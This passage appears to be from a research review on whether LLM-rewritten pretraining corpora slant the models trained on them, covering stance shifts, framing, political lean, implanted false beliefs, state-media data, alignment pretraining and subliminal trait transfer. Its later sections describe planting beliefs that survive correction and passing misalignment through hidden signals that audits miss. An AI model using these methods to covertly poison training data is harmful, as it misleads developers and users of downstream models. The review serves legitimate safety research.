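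Some of the reversals are probably measurement errors. The researchers scored stance with classifiers that were right about 87% of the time on posts and 90% on arguments, but only 82% on feminism. They used only originals that the classifiers had labeled correctly, so a mislabeled rewrite always counts as a reversal. Random errors would not produce reversal rates of 60.8% in one direction and 0.4% in the other, but a systematic error might. For example, if the anti-feminist posts in the classifier's training data were mostly rude, it could label a polite anti-feminist post as supportive.

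Two further results suggest that the shift is more than an artefact. A directional shift still appeared for most combinations of model and topic in the main analysis, which excluded all reversed posts. The shifts also changed as expected when the researchers gave the models ideological viewpoints to adopt. For instance, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

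The models' stated opinions only moderately predicted the slant of their rewrites, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed positive views when asked but tended to shift other people's posts against it.

### A more uniform style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined over 880,000 texts from seven datasets. They used about 778,000 of these, consisting of stories, local news articles and research abstracts, to track writing over time. Variation in writing complexity declined in all three groups after ChatGPT's release. This is a correlation, and the abstracts were already becoming more alike before the release.

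In the rewriting experiments, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished or rephrased about 10,400 texts. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% across datasets and models, but Gemini's rephrasing of Reddit stories produced no statistically significant fall, and Llama 3's grammar edits of research abstracts seem to have increased the variance.

The researchers also found that the rewrites shifted in one direction, which is slant and not only a loss of variety. They trained classifiers on original texts to predict each writer's age, gender and political party, then applied them to the rewrites. The classifiers labelled writers as Democrats, older or male more often than they should have. The effect for party was large, at 1.35 standard deviations. Because the classifiers rely on word choice and style, the result shows that models can change which group a text seems to come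 from while leaving its content mostly intact. It doesn't show that the rewrites argued for Democratic policies.

A simple check that a rewrite keeps the original's meaning would probably miss this slant. Sourati and colleagues scored how similar each rewrite was in meaning to its original, with 1 meaning identical, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues report large shifts, but their results do not necessarily contradict these high scores. They used different embedding models, and a similarity of 0.95 does not mean the same thing in every embedding model. They also compared the models' edits with people's edits, which were much smaller.

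In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models rewrote personal narratives with fewer first-person words, contractions and causal connectives such as "because", and often replaced explicit reasoning with abstract interpretation. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes in how narrators positioned themselves, but causal connectives still declined. A corpus of such rewrites might keep people's conclusions but lose some of their reasons.

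### Changed framing in summaries

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Their study is titled *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* and also *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed. The often-quoted rate of about 15% applies to the reviews, and the rates for news interviews were higher.

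These rates include changes in any direction. The study also breaks them down by direction, so the slant can be estimated. The average shifts below are calculated with negative scored as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1.

| Model | Reviews with changed framing | Average shift, reviews | Interviews with changed framing | Average shift, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | +0.01 | 24.8% | +0.04 |
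| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | −0.01 | 21.9% | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | +0.02 | 22.1% | +0.02 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | −0.13 | 26.2% | +0.07 |

The changes nearly cancel for three of the models but not for Phi-3-mini, whose summaries made reviews more negative and interviews more positive. This happened because the model moved both towards neutral, changing 21.2% of all reviews from positive to neutral and 13.1% of all interviews from negative to neutral. These opposite shifts would average only about −0.03 over equal numbers of reviews and interviews.

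The labels are a crude measure of framing. A rewrite can change emphasis without changing sentiment, as the reframed Mill Street paragraph probably does, and a text near the border between two labels can change category by chance. One remedy the researchers tested makes the model less likely to choose words with negative associations, so applying it to a whole corpus could introduce a positive slant.

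### Political lean in news summaries

Two studies from 2024 are the usual source for the claim that models shift news to the left. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) had LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and PaLM 2 summarise 20,344 articles on five divisive American issues. Each model wrote a default summary, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish the default version from each partisan version. Where the pro-Democratic version was harder to tell apart from the default, they concluded that the default leaned Democratic. The difference in classifier accuracy between the two comparisons was largest on gun control, at up to 9.49 percentage points.

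This method does not compare the default summary with its source article. If the articles already leaned Democratic, a faithful summary would lean the same way. The models may also have written more exaggerated Republican versions, which would be easier to tell apart.

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, did use human articles as a baseline. They had nine models write articles from journalists' summaries of 2,100 originals, then subtracted each original's political score from that of the generated version, which is close to this report's definition of slant. Articles by models trained to follow instructions scored further left than the originals, GPT-4's most of all, while those by base models differed little. This is relevant to rewriting pipelines because their generators have to follow instructions. However, the models had to invent most of each article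 from a few sentences, and all of them are now several generations old.

Newer findings are more mixed. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) asked Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, then used embeddings to measure whether each summary was closer to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same event. Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini's were further right than GPT's by 0.005 on the similarity scale, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. Embeddings may miss small changes in wording, so this is stronger evidence against a large lean than against a small one.

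The direction of the slant also varies between models. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models on summarising balanced sets of left, centre and right articles, so a neutral model should produce about a third of each. About half of the Llama 3 models' output leaned right. Smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while the largest leaned towards the centre-right. The slant of one model may therefore not help much in predicting the slant of another in the same family.

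Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that nine models' summaries tended towards the centre, and that Grok 4 was the most willing to express an ideology. Part of this centrist tendency may come from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro. When the commercial models tried to summarise articles faithfully, Gemini gave only 41% to 44% of their summaries the same political label as the source. But it did about as badly on complete original articles, and often labelled those as centrist too, so the low agreement does not establish that summarising removed the political lean.

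The study's other test is more informative for rewriting pipelines. When models were asked for right-leaning summaries, the judge recognised Grok 4's as right-leaning 83% of the time, compared with at most 17% for the four smaller open-weight models. Small generators might therefore have difficulty reproducing a right-wing columnist's framing even when the prompt requires it.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) provides the clearest recent sign of a slant. The AI summaries built into browsers expressed weaker partisan stances than their source articles, whether the outlet was left, centrist or right. But they weakened pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. Of 835 articles favourable to Republicans, 41.2% had their praise toned down in the summary.

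Unequal softening produces slant even if every single summary becomes more moderate. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of articles for and against a party, and a model tones down 40% of the favourable ones and 20% of the critical ones by one point each. The average shift is

½ × 0.4 × (−1) + ½ × 0.2 × (+1) = −0.1

A reviewer who read any of these summaries beside its source would probably see an improvement in neutrality.

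Some evidence suggests that models would instead copy the source's framing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models political questions in two versions, each using one side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The models were answering questions, so applying this result to rewriting is speculative. If it carries over, a model rewriting text would tend to keep or exaggerate each author's position, and the exaggerations could largely cancel if the sources included both sides.

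### How rewriting could shift a text

Several studies have measured whether rewriting softens a text. In *CLEAR*, Llama 3.1 rewrote argumentative texts to improve them, and the sentiment score fell by more than a fifth in 335 texts and rose by more than a fifth in 211. The average score fell from 13.2% to 11.4%, slightly closer to neutral, although *CLEAR* cites earlier findings of a positive tone in model-written text. Abdulhai and colleagues found more emotional words after rewriting, but both positive and negative words increased, so the balance between them in an essay could stay much the same.

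Softening also depends on the task. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked for engaging posts, among other things, and the rewrites often expressed stronger opinions than the originals. For example, Llama 3.1 8B turned a wry remark about a feminist's wish to improve the world into a proud declaration, and the score in favour of feminism rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

The cause of softening is uncertain. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to prefer cautious, centrist language, and point to Grok 4 as a model with looser restrictions. But they did not compare versions of one model with and without safety training, so other differences between Grok and its competitors could explain the result.

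A model can also weaken a text by adding hedges or declining to take a side. The neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial are an example, but the participants who submitted them had the model write much of the text. In the same paper's grammar edit, Claude Haiku instead deleted the student's "perhaps". It is still unknown whether models add more hedges than they remove when they rephrase a web page.

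**Omission.** In *CLEAR*, Llama 3.1 also reduced the number of premises and non-argumentative sentences. The study counted whole sentences, so some of this reduction comes from merging them. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the beginning of a source more than the middle or the end. In 4.0% to 7.6% of summaries, the resemblance was markedly stronger to the beginning than to the middle.

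These figures show that models omit content, but not that the omissions favour one side. The omissions could do so if authors tend to put one kind of content first. For instance, if reviewers usually praise a product before listing its faults, summaries that draw more on the opening would be more positive than the original reviews.

Some models decline to rewrite offensive posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues found refusal rates from 0.07% to 8.9%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had the highest rate, and no other model exceeded 2%. They removed the refusals before measuring the shift in opinion. They report the rates by model but not by stance, so their results don't show whether most of the refused posts were on one side.

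If they did, the effect could be considerable. Suppose a model is given 1,000 posts, half scored +1 and half −1, and refuses to rewrite 8.9% of them, all from the negative half. The average score would rise from 0 for the full set to about 0.1 for the remaining 911 posts, even if the model left their wording unchanged. The definition of slant used here does not cover this shift, because a refused document has no rewrite to compare with its source, so an audit would have to examine the missing documents separately.

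Instructing a model to write in a certain style can change a text's content as well as its style. Sourati and colleagues give a sample in which a narrator struggles against the straps that bind him to a chair. GPT-3.5's rewrite in an academic style removed the narrator and said that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". This is an extreme case, but an encyclopedia's style also discourages first-person experience and open advocacy.

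The change in style could favour whichever side already writes that way, as could the Nemotron-CC prompt that keeps only useful facts. The change is easy to demonstrate, but its effect on the balance of views is conjecture.

### Model judges and their own leanings

Most of these studies use a model to score the texts, which has biases of its own. Trhlik and Stenetorp compared several models as judges and found that Llama 2-Chat tended to label articles as right-wing, especially its own, while Mistral's models leaned left. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, subtracting the source's score from the rewrite's removes the bias.

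The subtraction does not help if the style of the rewrite affects the judge's assessment. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that models' political judgments can change when a text is reworded without altering its meaning. A generator that gave every page a similar style could therefore cause the same misjudgment each time. Averaging over a million pages would make this false slant look more certain.

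Models may also overestimate how much a change in wording matters to people. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), a model replaced emotive words in headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC. This had no effect on how conservative readers rated the headlines, but it clearly affected simulated readers based on six models. Reframing the headlines more deeply did make the human readers more receptive. An audit that used only a model as its judge might therefore report a slant that people would not notice. Such a slant could still matter, since pretraining text is used to train another model.

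### The missing comparison with web pages

No published study, or at least none that is easy to find, seems to measure how stance differs between a rewritten pretraining corpus and its source pages. Existing results from student essays and political posts may not carry over, because those texts are full of opinions, while many web pages are manuals, recipes or shop listings with little stance to shift. But the shift could be larger for pages that do express an opinion, because people rewriting pretraining text often ask for a new format, while most of the researchers asked for light edits or faithful summaries.

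The direction of the slant could also differ. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports that pretraining corpora contain 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The study examined the documents without rewriting them, so it describes the material a generator might start from but does not measure the effect of rewriting.

With such a mix, the pull towards the middle described earlier would slant the text to the right. The same generator might also show the tendencies that Tsirtsis and colleagues found, and turn posts against gun control into posts in favour of it. The net effect on a real corpus could go in either direction and would probably vary by topic.

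## Experiments that train models on slanted documents

A shift in a corpus matters only if it also shifts the model trained on that corpus and the change survives post-training. The cleanest test would be to train one model on web pages and another on slightly slanted rewrites of the same pages. No one seems to have published such a test, but several teams have trained models on openly slanted text, such as stories about trustworthy AI systems or news scripted by a government.

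### Documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AI

Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict such text makes a model behave like the systems in it. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of documents, written by other models, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

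Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers or users intend. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents about similar situations for each of the two models. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table gives the results before post-training.

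| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% suggests that the model learned more than the right answers to particular situations, although the textbook questions have the same format as the article questions and similar themes. The opposite arm had a much weaker effect, raising the score by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Both arms used the same amount of text, so the size of the effect can't be predicted from the share of the corpus alone.

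All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers then also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct a bad behaviour more easily if the model has already been exposed to it.

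Their post-training data mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with deception or the pursuit of power, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a determined developer could remove the effect. It is a more realistic test for a hidden slant, because a developer who hasn't noticed a slant won't design post-training to remove it.

Adding the documents about well-behaved AI late worked nearly as well as including them throughout. In one variant, a finished base model was trained on another billion tokens, half of them from these documents, which made up less than 0.1% of its total training text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Some of the models that received the documents about misaligned AI late remained more misaligned after post-training,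 so the reversal in the main experiment does not always occur.

Each condition had only one training run, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The study's error bars reflect only changes in prompt wording and the order of the two answers. The 36-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but the six-point rise could be. The average over seven ordinary benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% for the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AI throughout. A developer might have noticed this drop but could not have inferred from it that the model's attitudes had changed.

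### Implanted facts

Research on factual beliefs shows in more detail how deeply documents can change a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write 40,000 varied documents supporting a false claim, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They did this separately for 24 claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

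The trained models repeated the false claims and also applied them in other tasks. When asked to write code for a smart oven, a model would use the false temperature, and the claim also affected its estimates of related quantities, such as a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the beliefs persisted after the model was warned that it had just learned something false, and after a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In a test with a reasoning model, longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the beliefs.

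The plausibility of the implanted falsehood made a large difference. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented details of recent events.

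A rewriting model that altered facts would probably produce errors of this plausible kind, for example by replacing "some residents" with "most residents", which makes the results worrying. In other respects, they are weak evidence about rewriting. Every synthetic document supported the same claim, whereas a rewriting model's errors would be spread over millions of unrelated claims, and few would ever be repeated. The experiments also started from models that had finished post-training, so they can't show whether post-training would remove such a belief. The researchers note that they studied isolated facts, not values.

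Slocum and colleagues added the ordinary web pages partly because models trained without them brought up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions. Models trained with the pages still believed the claim but did this less often. The common practice of mixing in raw text may therefore make a claim less conspicuous without weakening the model's belief in it much, if the raw text doesn't contradict the claim.

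Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models can come to believe a claim even when their training documents flag it as false. According to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, some models trained on documents that denied the singer Ed Sheeran's supposed athletic success still believed he would easily win a sprint. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real Olympic champion, reduced the average rate of belief across six claims to 39.9%. If the same happens in pretraining, a generator that repeats a dubious claim with a careful disclaimer might still teach the claim to models trained on its output.

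### News scripted by the state

Political attitudes are closer to slant than isolated facts are. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training corpus taken from the web, for long passages from articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of the text.

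State media can make up a larger share of web data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports a share as high as 17.8% in Uyghur.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining versions of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on scripted news, other state-controlled news from the same years on similar topics, or random Chinese web pages. They then trained each version to follow instructions in English and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers first tested the model at this point, so the effect may have appeared earlier.

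When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

The 80% figure measures how often answers were more favourable, not by how much. Some of the increase came from training on Chinese text of any kind, since all three sets of documents made answers more favourable. The scripted articles had the strongest effect. The researchers had matched the other news to them by topic and date, so the difference probably comes from how the scripted articles covered events. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model can pick up the framing of news, although the scripted articles may also have included different facts.

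The effect survived training on instructions in English, but this post-training was light and did not cover Chinese politics. The researchers also warn that the most recent training data influences a model most, and that they trained their model on the state media just before the instructions. In a real pretraining run, such articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

They looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%. This result is consistent with an effect of training data but doesn't isolate it, because Chinese text that the state did not write may also be more favourable to China than English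 text.

The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other text. A generator that rewrites much of a corpus meets the first condition, its habits of phrasing could meet the second, and it could meet all three if the corpus is in a language with little other text.

### Harmful web pages rewritten in the open

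Of these experiments, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in design to corpus rewriting, because it deliberately rewrote existing pages to change a model's attitudes. It used classifiers to rate web pages for harmful content from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the moderately harmful pages to explain the risks or the moral context, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. The result was a public collection of 100 billion tokens.

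In one published example, the source is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent tells a child about a painful part of the country's history and the importance of treating everyone with kindness. The published part of the conversation mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. Most readers would approve of the added attitude, but the example shows that a generator can drop facts while adding one.

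The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of the corpus. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after safety training and then further training on school mathematics. Each row from the third on adds to the one above it.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
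| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Examples of refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Training on the rewritten pages instead of raw text reduced compliance by only about five points, even though the rewriting was overt and covered a huge amount of text. The project's best-known figure, 8.4%, also depends on the refusals, the moral lessons, and a warning marker that the model learns to associate with harmful text and then avoids generating.

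Immediately after safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after the extra mathematics training. Post-training had hidden the effect of the pretraining text without removing it. A developer who compared two assistants only right after safety training could wrongly conclude that the effect of a slanted corpus had disappeared.

The change had little effect on ordinary benchmarks, where models trained with rewritten text scored about as well as those trained on raw text. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), introduced the same data at different points in a run of 600 billion tokens. Average scores on seven benchmarks stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, and the model that received the data from the start scored highest. A developer who judged the corpus by this average would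 have seen the rewritten text as a slight improvement.

The best time to introduce the rewritten data depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary generation, models that began on the safest pages and received the rewritten data after 20% of training did well both before and after post-training. With a method that uses the warning marker to steer the model's output, including the data from the start worked better. Tice and colleagues found late additions nearly as effective as early ones, so the results together don't support a simple rule about timing.

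### Framing with the claim held fixed

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) isolates framing more closely than the other studies. The researchers had a model restate each of 191,817 factual claims in five ways, for example by attributing it to an authority, presenting it as common knowledge or making it sensational. A second model checked that the assertion had not changed.

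The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to label claims as true or false and reduced the penalty for accepting false claims in one chosen framing. The model learned to predict the labels, not the wording of the claims, so the experiment tests how framing affects judgment after training that penalizes errors unevenly. It does not test whether a model absorbs the framing of its training text, although the claims would be good material for that.

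De Lima and colleagues report that when they reduced the penalty for claims attributed to an authority, the average probability that the model gave to false claims of this kind rose by 0.053, while accuracy stayed within 0.015 of its previous level. The probability rose by a similar amount, between 0.047 and 0.056, for false claims in the other framings and in their original form. The training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to accept false claims in general, rather than more sensitive to appeals to authority.

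Other results also make the framing effect look weak. Reducing the penalty for randomly chosen false claims had about twice the overall effect (0.109), the emotional framing had no clear effect, and another model, Mistral 7B, moved in the opposite direction. The stable accuracy is not very reassuring either, because it was only about 54%, and guessing gives 50%. Still, the study shows that a model's errors can shift in one direction while its average score stays nearly the same. No one has yet tested whether a corpus that keeps every assertion and changes only the framing would shift a model.

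### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

The 6,400 articles that changed Llama 2's politics were all it read at that stage of training, so the experiment doesn't show that 6,400 would be enough in a larger mix of text. Slocum and colleagues' false documents made up half of the training text. Only Tice and colleagues mixed their documents into a full pretraining run at a share as low as 1%.

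The effect of slanted documents on a model may depend on their number or on their share of the corpus. Suppose that 6,400 slanted documents in a corpus of 10 million are just enough to produce some effect. In a corpus of a billion documents, 6,400 would still be enough if the effect depends on number, but it would take 640,000 if the effect depends on share. To find out which is true, researchers would have to train models on corpora of different sizes while keeping the number of slanted documents constant. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question for the attitudes they studied and point to work by Souly and colleagues (2025) on fixed quantities of data.

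Whether the effect depends on the number of slanted documents or on their share of the corpus matters a great deal for an outsider who plants pages on the web. If a fixed number is enough, a larger corpus offers no protection. The distinction matters less for a slanted generator, because the number of documents it alters grows with the corpus. If a developer always rewrites half the corpus, both the number and the share remain large.

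The answer may also differ between facts and attitudes. The corpus may contain nothing that contradicts an obscure false claim, so a fixed number of documents could plausibly be enough to teach it. For an attitude to immigration, the share of slanted documents is more likely to matter, because the model also reads many other documents about immigration. The relevant share would then be the share of text on that subject. The filter that Tice and colleagues used to find discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, so their added documents, at 1% of the corpus, could have been around a tenth of its text about AI.

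### A few strong leans or many slight ones

Most of these experiments add new, strongly slanted documents about one subject, while a slanted generator would change many existing documents slightly. The average shift can be the same in both cases. For example, the average moves by 0.01 whether 1% of a corpus moves by a full point on some scale or half of it moves by 0.02.

The effect on a model is probably smaller in the second case, but this is an inference, because none of the experiments compares the two. A model learns to reproduce the patterns in its training text, so if a generator raises the share of approving words from 50% to 55%, the model will most likely use approving words 55% of the time. By contrast, a story in which an AI system explains why it accepts shutdown contains a lesson that a model can apply to new situations, and Tice and colleagues supplied millions of such stories.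 Rewriting alone had a modest effect in Safety Pretraining, which also suggests that the large shifts in the other experiments are a poor guide to what slight rewording would do.

However, there is some evidence that an attitude can spread widely through a model even when the text hardly ever states it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions were written as if by someone who felt incapable, unlovable or worthless, or the opposite. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of them. The models still became 14 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose answers that matched the belief on kinds of question they had not trained on. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained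 on the reactions of someone who felt incapable also answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief.

These beliefs were about the self, and every reaction in a set expressed the same one. The effect weakened when the researchers mixed in reactions based on a second belief, and it fell to between 51% and 61% of its size when they presented the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet. A web corpus contains many conflicting attitudes, mostly in other people's voices, which could weaken the effect of a slight common shift. But a generator that rewrites most of the text on a subject leaves less unaltered text to counteract the shift.

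A slight slant might also be harder to remove than its size suggests, because developers are unlikely to train against a small difference in how a model describes trade unions or nuclear power if nobody has noticed it. These experiments do not show whether a student model can pick up a trait from text that does not visibly express it.

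## Experiments in which wording alone carries a trait

Research on subliminal learning raises the possibility that a generator could also influence a student through rewrites that keep every fact, emphasis and opinion of their sources. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that does not express it, apparently because the teacher's choice of words, or even of numbers, contains faint traces of the trait.

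### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and published a journal version in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the teacher's sequences, which contained only numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the journal version, students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

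Code written by the teacher had the same effect as numbers. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment, and its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model.

### Faithful paraphrases

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested paraphrasing, which is closer to rewriting web pages than generating number sequences is. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. Another model wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes use lenses. The researchers instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, think about it all the time and fill its answers with that love. They then gave the teacher each sentence, with strict instructions to restate it faithfully and leave out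 its own views.

A model judge scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed any containing words related to the animal. For eagles, the banned words included "sharp", "powerful" and "vision" as well as obvious ones like "wing". When a second, newer judge rescored a sample, it rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted.

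The student trained on 10,000 prompt-paraphrase pairs for ten passes. A control student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, GPT-4.1 nano with no instruction about animals. Both students then answered 50 questions about their favourite animal, 200 times each. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the first student named its teacher's animal than the control did.

| Teacher's animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences disparaging the animal |
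|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The increase was larger for owls than for elephants and wolves, but it varied more from question to question, so it could be due to chance.

For the last column, the teacher paraphrased 1,000 hostile statements about its favourite animal, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". Students trained on these paraphrases still named the animal more often, by about as much as students trained on the unrelated sentences. A student of the neutral teacher, trained on the same hostile statements, named dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the 31.8% for the model before any training, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the increase.

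Among the hostile sentences that the second judge flagged, the researchers found seven about dolphins in which the paraphrase had softened or reversed the criticism. One changed a suggestion to reallocate dolphin budgets into one to redirect money towards dolphins. But these seven were only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, and they can't explain the results for unrelated sentences.

The tone may also have differed slightly. In the unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Chance probably produced many of the differences in such lists, which select the most unevenly used words from a large vocabulary, and the researchers did not test them for significance. They also did not have people systematically check fidelity, so they could not fully rule out subtle differences in meaning.

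Even so, comparing each rewritten text with its source to measure slant would not reveal this effect. A sentence about microscopes takes no stance on dolphins before or after rewriting, so the average change in stance is zero no matter how many sentences an auditor scores.

The result also appears in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to pass on a preference for tigers, with that model as both teacher and student.

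### How small choices could add up

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) summarises one explanation, from Schrodi and colleagues, of how wording alone can carry a trait. At most points in a text, the preceding words largely determine the next token, but at some points several tokens are about equally likely, and a teacher's preference can tip the choice between them. Schrodi and colleagues call these divergence tokens.

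The choices add up over many texts, just as a small shared slant does, and a model trained on all those texts can pick up the pattern even though no single choice reveals the preference.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, describe a similar build-up inside the student. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Let Δ be the direction in which a trait moved the teacher's weights, and let δᵢ be the small change that training example *i* makes to the student's weights. The student's total movement towards the teacher is then approximately

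Σ δᵢ · Δ

where the dot measures how far the two changes point the same way. If the examples push the student even slightly in the direction of Δ on average, the pushes add up. This argument assumes that both models start from the same weights, because a direction that means "prefers dolphins" in one set of weights may mean nothing in another.

Hatami and colleagues experimented with models that process both images and text. They trained teacher models to prefer pictures of a certain animal, then had them count geometric shapes and write number sequences that depended on the count. Student models trained on these sequences chose pictures of that animal up to about 10 points more often than control students, and more training data could strengthen the effect.

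It is less clear which feature of the text carries the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recorded how often a biased teacher wrote each number first in a sequence. They then drew numbers at random with the same frequencies to build new sequences, so that neither the order of the numbers nor the prompt contained any information. These random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its responses sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The signal seems to lie partly in overall frequencies and partly in which token appears in which context, in proportions that vary by model, so an auditor who only counted words could miss much of it.

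### The log-linear account

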